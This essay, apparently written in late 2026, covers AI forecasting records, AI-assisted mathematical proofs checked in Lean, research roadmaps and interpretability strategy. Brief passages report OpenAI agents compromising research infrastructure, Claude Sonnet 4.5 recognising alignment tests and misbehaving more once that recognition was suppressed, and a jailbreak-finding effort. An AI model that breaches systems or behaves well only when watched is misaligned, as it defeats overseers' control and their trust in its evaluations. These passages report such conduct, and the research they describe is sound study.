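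Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year implies a doubling time of about 216 days. That is slightly slower than the rate METR had measured since 2019 and much slower than the rate since 2023, which would have given about 5.8 hours. METR measured those rates at 50% success, so the comparison is only approximate. The experts apparently expected the recent acceleration to fade. Todd says he made a similar mistake in early 2025, when his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. By 2026 he expected about 6 hours.

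### What the scores can show so far

Epoch AI scored another group, 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey about the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table combines their record with the other forecasts.

| What they forecast | Who | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
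| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem, 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | About 0.6% |
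| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd concludes from his own scoring that almost everyone underestimated AI, superforecasters and the public most of all. He is probably right about the direction of the errors, but scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates the pattern. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as a score passes it, even in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. Early scoring will therefore show mostly underestimates, even if the errors eventually balance out.

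The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions closed at the end of 2025, and its record is more mixed. Respondents' forecasts were too low on two of the survey's five benchmarks, too high on one, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath and a test of machine-learning research. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Respondents therefore forecast a year of benchmark scores fairly well, but their accuracy didn't show which group was right about when AI would match people at everything.

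The miss on revenue is harder to explain away. Even this group, more bullish than almost anyone, expected about half of what the companies earned. Epoch AI suggests that an outdated starting figure explains part of the miss, but the three companies' revenue rate grew nearly fivefold in a year, while respondents typically extrapolated two- or threefold growth. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may instead be too high.

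### AI 2027 and the company leaders

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Many readers thought its pace was absurdly fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compared the scenario with events up to August 2026 and judged that progress was moving at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the world was roughly two to five months behind the scenario after 16 months. If the pace held steady at 80%, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen six months late.

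Two of those three forecasters helped write the scenario, so they were assessing their own predictions. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, while by Todd's figures Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario described the course its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median dates, so they should have expected a small delay.

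This is a very good record, but it covers the easier part of the scenario. The events up to 2026 mostly required existing trends to continue. The later ones depend on AI enormously speeding up its own development, and the accuracy of the earlier predictions is only modest evidence that this will happen.

Todd thinks company leaders have forecast AI progress better than their reputation for hype suggests. In his view, someone who heard a leader promise something in six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a solution to a Millennium problem might be a year and a half away. OpenAI announced one about 20 months later. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a similar forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

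AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had assessed five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions and checks its grades with AI models, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI leaders are right.

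The fourth failed forecast dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Hinton was forecasting how well software would read scans, but the site graded his forecast on how many radiologists had jobs. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and hospitals need more than a good test score before they change who reads them.

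Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and he says they were right. This was a fairly easy forecast, since economies usually change slowly. But someone who predicted the benchmark results perfectly, and assumed that this progress would soon affect national output and employment, would have been badly wrong about the economy.

LEAP does not settle the leaders' biggest claim, that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive soon. Several have predicted it between 2026 and 2029, while in spring 2026 the median expert forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. To count as AGI under LEAP's definition, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

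### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and questions that needed a new idea. The median LEAP expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less for 2040, and another quarter said 81% or more. In June 2026, the median forecast among 17 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) was still December 2035, although their question required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result.

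One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the median forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says Hassabis's remark influenced him more than anything else. He gave 2% for 2027, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

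Mayland's 2% will therefore probably score well, even though AI systems solved two of the problems in 2026. He suspected that the same rules had kept other people's forecasts for 2030 low. But the median expert gave 10% for 2027, a date the rules made almost impossible, so many experts had probably not considered the rules. Their median forecast of 20% for 2030 seems to reflect doubt about AI more than the effect of the rules.

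The results then arrived within about six months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July Anthropic's Fable model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to that conjecture, any polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant (roughly, one that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere) can be reversed by another polynomial map. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This result means that no method using polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant.

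The Navier–Stokes problem has the most complicated status. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time, or "blow up". On September 3, Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, called a mainly AI-generated solution "increasingly realistic". Five days later, OpenAI announced a solution showing that flows can blow up, with a Lean proof and a written manuscript.

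In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A computer can certify the formal proof without establishing that the manuscript is right. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released their own AI-assisted proof of blow-up, also checked in Lean, for a fluid with no outside force. So mathematicians have an answer, but the written account still needs work. Under its rules, the Clay Institute can't award its prize before late 2028.

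### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if all the non-trivial zeros lie on one particular line, the count of primes stays as close as possible to its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

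Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system in the 1940s. Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary method for it, which works roughly like this:

1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every point you want to count.
2. Arrange for it to have a repeated zero at each of those points, say m times over.
3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m points.

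The bound improves as m grows. Stepanov showed that a zero repeats by taking derivatives of the polynomial, but ordinary whole numbers can't be differentiated, and nobody knew a good equivalent for them.

Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on the problem, and had tried to learn any tool that might help. In early October 2026, he and Claude found a new argument in a simplified setting that resembled Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. That month, OpenAI released an argument ruling out Siegel zeros, a possible kind of exception to the generalised hypothesis, and Alpöge recognised the same pattern in it. Other mathematicians were studying OpenAI's argument too, and in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to use AI to explore how it worked.

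Alpöge then steered the work towards a setting where the trick might apply to the primes. The two of them found a way to get the equivalent of a double zero, and saw that they could raise the number by applying more theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one system of symmetries to another. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X. By this stage Claude was far ahead of Alpöge, who says he has little command of this part of the theory. He announced the proof on November 20, about six weeks after the first argument.

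### How Lean checked the proof

Alpöge released no paper because the written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He published only the proof in Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and the basic axioms by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether they understood it.

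But a checked proof is only useful if it proves the right statement. For instance, someone could change the definition of the zeta function so that the hypothesis became trivially true. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the statement in Lean means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it depends on a flaw in the kernel.

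In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks on the university computers at Waterloo. All 175,187 files (about 17 million lines) compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel then accepted every file a second time, and a separately written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. The Lean community had meanwhile confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics.

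On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version, about 220 times shorter, which six kernels accepted.

Also on November 20, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. About eight hours after posting the proof, Vakil added a note that readers using AI models had found problems in it.

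### A fixed goal, reached directly

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the claim that making a great achievement an objective makes it less likely. Riemann set the goal in 1859, and it never changed. Before October 2026, nobody could have listed the remaining steps, and mathematicians had no score for measuring how close they were. The objective was ambitious, and Alpöge and Claude achieved it by pursuing it directly.

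Stanley and Lehman could reply that direct attempts had failed for 167 years, and that what changed was the arrival of language models, which grew out of work unrelated to number theory. This supports a weaker version of the thesis, that ambitious goals often need stepping stones that people produced for other reasons. It doesn't support giving up the goal, because once the tool existed, someone still had to apply it to the problem.

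Even the weaker version needs some qualification. By 2026 AI companies were training their models intensively on mathematics, so the last stage of the tool's development was aimed at mathematics, though not at this problem. Many of the mathematical stepping stones also resembled the goal. The result from the 1940s is called the Riemann hypothesis for curves, and mathematicians studied it partly because of the resemblance. A committee that funded the work most similar to the Riemann hypothesis would have funded it.

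Alpöge's search was also less single-minded than the outcome suggests. He spent time on a simplified problem, noticed something surprising and changed direction to follow it. Stanley and Lehman recommend something similar, but Alpöge kept asking whether each discovery could help with the primes. Unlike the maze program, a person or an AI can use a goal to recognise a useful step without scoring every step by its distance from the goal.

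Navier–Stokes is weaker evidence against the thesis. Alpöge and Buckmaster had earlier extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa much further to show that solutions of several related fluid equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this method as adding small, rapid ripples that the slower flow then amplifies. For the November proof, they instead used a computer to build an approximate solution that blows up, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao calls this one of the expected paths. Mathematicians knew roughly what they needed, so by 2026 the objective may have been closer to modest, despite its fame.

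OpenAI's October release suggests another way to use AI in mathematics. It contained 377 results, and according to Quanta Magazine, most came from a single prompt. Each problem was a fixed objective, but OpenAI didn't need to solve any particular one. Trying hundreds of problems and publishing the ones that get solved looks closer to Stanley and Lehman's advice than Alpöge's six weeks did. The number of solved problems is little help in estimating the chance of solving a chosen one unless we also know how many attempts failed.

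### Why checkable goals may be special

Other people can check each of these results without trusting whoever found it, which isn't possible for most ambitious goals. The clearest case is the Jacobian counterexample, whose polynomials were far harder to find than to check. Anyone can work out the determinant, confirm that it is constant, and then show that two different inputs give the same output, so the polynomial map has no inverse.

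*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. There are good reasons to expect this gap. When a computer can grade the answers, developers can train a model on millions of problems, and they can let it attempt a new problem a huge number of times and discard the failures. Neither method works well when a person has to spend a week judging each attempt. The AI-written evaluations that METR's staff found useless are an example of open-ended work.

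A checker also makes very long arguments possible. If each of the 1,484,729 declarations behind the Riemann proof had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, the proof would contain about 15 errors on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in three million. Readers can repair small slips in human proofs because they understand the idea. Nobody understood this proof well enough to do that, so it needed a machine to catch every slip.

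But a checker doesn't remove deception. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but it can't show whether the result leads towards the Riemann hypothesis or into a dead end. Mathematicians could have collected true and useless theorems forever, much as Shieber's contestants kept making springs. A checker provides reliable stepping stones, and a person or a model still has to choose among them. Claude's suggestion about the chain of lifts is evidence that models have become good at this in at least one subject.

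The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks only partly explains which forecasters were right. Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the work, and expected AI to affect radiologists' jobs and raise public concern sooner than it did. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern. Customers paid far more than expected for tools they use mostly on messy, everyday work, though programming may account for much of that money.

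Even in mathematics, a computer can check only part of what people want. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was an answer but not yet a solution, because a solution includes a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. They add that mathematicians also invent concepts, ask new questions and connect distant fields, and that no program can grade this work. Before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao had worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Much of the problem's value was in what people would discover while trying to solve it. An answer had little direct practical value, since engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work.

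A proof that only a computer can follow could be hard to build on, much as a search aimed directly at the Picbreeder skull produced a copy that was much harder to build on than the original. There are early signs that this will change, since the shorter Riemann proof appeared within five days and Rubinstein soon had a 265-page guide to the argument, written with three AI systems. The guide still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

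## Roadmaps and portfolios when the steps are uncertain

Research planners have to fund particular steps, while forecasters can give a wide range of dates. In the early 1980s, the Japanese and American governments each started a ten-year programme that included AI. Both completed many of their planned steps but ended far from their goals.

### Milestones without the goal

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners wanted computers that could hold a conversation, reason over large stores of knowledge, and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. They chose to pursue this through logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows. They planned to build a single-processor machine for this first, then a language for running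 such programs on many processors at once, and then large parallel machines.

The engineers did all of this. They developed a parallel language called KL1, and by 1992 their largest prototype had 512 processors. Their machines could make over 100 million logical inferences a second, the low end of the original target.

But nobody had shown that faster inference would produce a translator. Somebody still had to write down the rules of each language, and there were always more exceptions. Around 1990, IBM researchers who had come from speech recognition instead used the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which words tend to translate which. Their method needed almost no logical inference. Ordinary workstations also improved so quickly that few customers wanted a special machine. The planners were right that AI would need parallel hardware, though today's chips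 use it for arithmetic rather than logical inference.

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Its planners started from three military uses: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system for managing naval battles. They worked down to the vision, speech and reasoning software these would need, and then to the chips. The vehicle had a schedule of demonstrations at increasing speeds. In 1985 it followed a road at walking pace, and within about two years it could reach 20 kilometres an hour.

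The vehicle got faster on its test road, but its speed was little guide to what was still missing. Shadows, mud or a change in the light could confuse its software, and tuning it for one road helped little on the next. DARPA ended the vehicle project in 1988. The programme did help pay for a useful step at Carnegie Mellon University, where Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer from examples of a person driving. Under the 1983 plan, programs built from hand-written rules were supposed to do much of that work.

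A roadmap helps people coordinate work on known steps and notice delays. It is much less likely to help them see that those steps won't reach the goal, because the milestones and the steps come from the same assumptions.

### The chipmakers' red boxes

Semiconductor companies had much better results with roadmaps. American chipmakers began theirs in 1992, and companies in Europe and Asia later joined them. They published tables of what each part of chipmaking would have to achieve, up to 15 years ahead. Their main shared measure was the size of a chip's smallest repeated features. With each generation, they aimed to shrink lengths to about 0.7 times what they had been, which would fit about twice as many transistors in the same area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

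A company that made lenses or chemicals could look up in the roadmap how precise or pure its products would have to be in six years. The editors acknowledged that they didn't know every step, and coloured a box red if no known manufacturing method could reach the value in it.

A red box on the roadmap gave researchers a definite target. In the 1990s DARPA asked for transistors that would work below 25 nanometres. Chenming Hu's group at Berkeley developed the FinFET, in which the current flows through a raised fin so that the gate can control it from several sides. Processors with FinFETs went on sale in 2012.

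But the shared measure didn't cover everything customers wanted. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds of almost 29 gigahertz by 2016. Transistors kept shrinking, but chips that switched much faster would have overheated, so fast processors sold in 2016 ran at 4 or 5 gigahertz.

A roadmap can be useful even with steps missing, as long as people can specify precisely what each missing step must do and test candidates for it. A transistor that switches off properly at 20 nanometres is a requirement of this kind, whereas "understand language" was too vague to test, at least in 1982.

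### Dated goals at AI companies

AI companies still publish goals with dates, some of which resemble entries in the chipmakers' tables. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks, or ways to get past a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had "moderate confidence" and a technical path in mind, but warned that progress might be hard to predict. Anthropic met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal was modest in the sense used here, and the comparison with outsiders made it fairly clear what would count as success.

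OpenAI's best-known dated goals are much larger. Its chief executive announced that the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it had reached the intern goal, and gave March 2028 as the date for the researcher. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was judging this by its own metrics.

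An intern works on tasks somebody else has defined, while a researcher also decides which tasks are worth defining. OpenAI's data suggest that its agents were still doing mostly the intern's part. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. This is weak evidence, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

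The intern goal was probably modest when OpenAI set it, since agents were already completing increasingly long tasks. The 2028 goal is harder to classify because there is no agreed measure of how well a system chooses research problems. OpenAI could make steady progress on coding and experiments without knowing how far it still is from building an AI researcher. By December 2026 it had not announced reaching the 2028 goal.

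Events outside the technical plan can also delay a dated goal. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on the Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Because researchers had other projects ready, they could move that work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

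### A field that chose both

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers, and they have been arguing openly about which kind of objective to pursue. For years the field's ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from that goal.

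They had been disappointed by progress towards it, and newer models behaved in ways that made safety problems easier to study directly. But they think the strongest argument for the change is that the new approach seems to have more impact. One case study of the old approach is their work on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features that people can hopefully understand. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct the original activity. The error went down, but nobody knew whether that brought them closer to their goal. When the researchers tested whether detectors built from these features worked better on unfamiliar data, they mostly did not.

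They now choose an intermediate goal that matters for safety, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task they can test on today's models. They try simple methods first. When they follow their curiosity instead, they aim to get good evidence within two weeks and drop the direction if nothing looks promising.

Their leading example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model misbehaved in 0% of some alignment tests. The model was recognising the tests. Researchers there found a direction in its internal activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and far more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better.

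Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may stop working at any time, and future AI will probably differ a lot from today's models. People who understand why a method works have a better chance of noticing when it's about to fail.

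Gao also says that progress toward the ambitious goal can be measured. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new, unusually sparse models to do this, which is easier than explaining an existing model. He says that every method still scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. That is a sensible way to look for a path, but the early gains could still be a case of the first-step fallacy.

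One commenter replied that full human understanding of an AI system is unattainable because no person could keep all the detail in mind. The commenter still wanted the ambitious work in the field's portfolio. This seems better than asking everyone to agree. A team that needs results in two years has good reason to choose a modest objective, and the field loses little unless every other team does the same.

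In December 2026 another large team shifted in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully, but now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. The company also needs to explain incidents that have already happened.

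The announcement came just as other researchers were returning to an old approach to the ambitious goal. The field had mostly given up on studying single neurons, partly because of a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored zero. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the early evidence. Using better tools and newer models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in one large language model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative signals separately.

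Other work from that November partly supports him. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives Goodfire's technical evidence that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which tested 23 models, reports that larger ones need more neurons for each piece of text they process. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, though these make up a smaller share of its neurons. So even if people can read each neuron, they may not be able to follow all of them together.

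It is too early to say whether this route goes much further. It was available because some people had kept working on it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering models. The revival has also attracted commercial interest. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

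### Planning without a complete list of steps

One well-known planning method is a set of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s. He asked applicants to explain in plain language what they were trying to do, and to say how people did it at the time. He also asked what was new in their approach, who would care, what it would cost, how long it would take, and what "exams" would check for success halfway and at the end.

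These questions help expose the gaps in a plan like the Summer Vision Project, where several parts were named but not worked out. But passing the exams may not mean much. The target for DARPA's speech programme in the 1970s was a system that could handle a 1,000-word vocabulary with under 10% error. A program called Harpy met this target in 1976, but only for sentences that followed a very restrictive grammar.

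Heilmeier's questions are also more compatible with stepping stones than they may look. John Ambrose Fleming could easily have answered them for the vacuum tube if he had proposed it as a better radio detector. He would have failed only if the funder had insisted on knowing how the tube would help to build a computer. Funders can therefore ask for a clear next result without asking how it serves a distant goal. Stanley would probably still object, since he thinks grant applications kill innovation, for reasons covered in Jim O'Shaughnessy's interview *The Trap of the Objective*.

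Another method is to work backwards from the goal. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make powerful AI safe, wants to estimate how likely a model is to fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, sets out the steps he hopes for:

1. Watch the model's training and detect structure as it forms.
2. Use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour.
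3. Estimate the chance of catastrophic failure from it.
4. Train the model to make that chance smaller.

He then lists the ingredients this would require. Researchers can start on concrete problems even though the whole pipeline doesn't exist, and Winer says that progress on them has clarified the larger plan. But one ingredient may be impossible, in which case work on the others could be wasted. It makes sense to start with the ingredient most likely to fail, even if another would give quicker results.

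A funder can also choose people and let them pick the problems. Stanley's best argument for this is that someone who finds an idea interesting is drawing on a lifetime of experience, whereas nobody can see the path to a distant objective. In a 2011 paper, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on project grants from the NIH. The Hughes scientists produced more of the most highly cited papers and also more flops, as we would expect if they took more risks. However, the institute may simply have been good at spotting people about to do great work, and its funding was also more generous. Experience can mislead too, since the experts who dismissed neural networks were also experienced.

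A funder can keep unfinished ideas alive cheaply. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, when most AI researchers had lost interest in them. A funder can't support every abandoned idea, and most may not deserve it. But a laboratory could record why each idea failed and try it again when that reason no longer applies, for example when computing becomes ten times cheaper.

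X, the laboratory that Google set up for radical projects, uses its failures in a similar way. In *How Chasing After Nothing Accelerates Innovation*, Watson (2018) says his team at X abandons weak ideas as soon as it can, then uses the dead ends as starting points for new ones. It moves to engineering only once it has a promising concept. One project he mentions, internet balloons in the stratosphere, later flew but couldn't cover its costs. Alphabet, by then Google's parent company, closed it in 2021. Abandoning ideas quickly saves money, but it can also eliminate ideas that take longer to show promise, as a two-week test would presumably have eliminated the neurons of 2023.

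Stanley's nine-person team at Lila Sciences is the most direct attempt to put his argument into practice. Much of its work uses quality-diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites, which keep the best solution of each kind instead of a single winner. This gives researchers more to build on when they don't know what they will need. One team member, Thomas Sheppard, had seen this benefit earlier as an intern at a company making synthetic diamonds. He kept analysing a batch he was supposed to throw out, and it turned out to be what the company needed.

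Still, the team has objectives. Its projects include new mRNA treatments and quantum dots (tiny crystals useful in electronics), and some of its work is done "to pay the bills". David D'Ambrosio, who works on the team, says that "having a grounded goal helps you focus the research", because real experiments reveal assumptions that held only in toy problems. The company's profile of the team contains anecdotes but no results to compare with a conventional laboratory's, so the approach is reasonable to try but doesn't yet have much of a record.

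### Splitting a budget

Most of these methods leave open how much to spend on long shots. Suppose a funder has $100 million. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- Spending x million dollars on a known path brings benefits worth 20√x million dollars. The full budget would bring $200 million, and a quarter of it would bring $100 million.
- Each long shot costs $1 million and has the same small, independent chance of finding a missing step.
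- Finding the step is worth $1 billion, and finding it twice adds nothing.

If p is the chance that one long shot works and the funder pays for n of them, the expected benefit in millions of dollars is:

20√(100 − n) + 1,000 × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

The table shows the value of n that makes this as large as possible.

| Chance that one long shot works | Best amount to spend on long shots | Chance that at least one works | Expected benefit |
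|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | 0% | $200 million |
| 0.3% | $82 million | 22% | $303 million |
| 1% | $94 million | 61% | $660 million |
| 10% | $42 million | 99% | $1,140 million |

The split between long shots and the known path depends mostly on the chance that one long shot works. At 0.1%, a long shot and the last million spent on the known path each bring an expected $1 million, so there is no reason to move any money. At 0.3%, the long shots should get most of the budget. At 10%, they should get less than at 0.3%, because 42 attempts are almost certain to include a success.

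A funder can hardly tell a 0.1% chance of success from a 0.3% chance. The probability that 200 long shots all fail is 82% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one. Two sensible people could therefore look at the same 200 failures and disagree about whether to raise or cut the budget.

The best split also depends on the value of the discovery. If it were worth $3 billion, even a 0.1% chance would justify spending $87 million on long shots. Whether the long shots are independent affects the split less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all rely on the same mistaken idea and cannot work, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance of success. Each one's overall chance is still 1%, but the best amount to spend on them falls from $94 million to $78 million, and the chance of finding the step falls from 61% to 40%. A funder in that position would do better to look for long shots that rely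 on different ideas than to adjust the split.

Cheaper tests can also change how much a laboratory should spend on long shots. If each test cost a third as much, the chance of success per million dollars would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%, and the best amount to spend on long shots would rise from zero to $82 million. But if the cheaper test also missed two out of three of the ideas that would have worked, the gain would disappear and the best amount would return to zero.

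## Timelines when AI does part of the research

AI can reduce the effort needed to test each idea and help researchers think of more ideas to test. AI companies now use their own models for both, so the rate at which they find missing steps may change a great deal during the forecast period. Timeline models, which estimate when an AI capability will arrive, are designed to include this feedback, but they provide much less information about the missing steps themselves.

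### A threshold in place of the missing steps

Many of these models measure progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a company uses four times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute becomes 12 times as high. The modeller guesses how much effective compute a capability needs, then estimates when developers will have that much. An invention like the transformer appears only as part of the average growth in efficiency.

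This assumes that the necessary ideas will keep arriving about as they have before. That is reasonable when developers can make up for one missing improvement with another, but riskier when the goal needs a particular ability that nobody knows how to build, such as learning a job over several years, because better efficiency elsewhere may not produce it. A modeller can allow for this by treating the threshold as very uncertain, but must also guess how uncertain to make it.

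The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, first used METR's time horizon to set the threshold for an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon is required, or whether any finite one would be enough.

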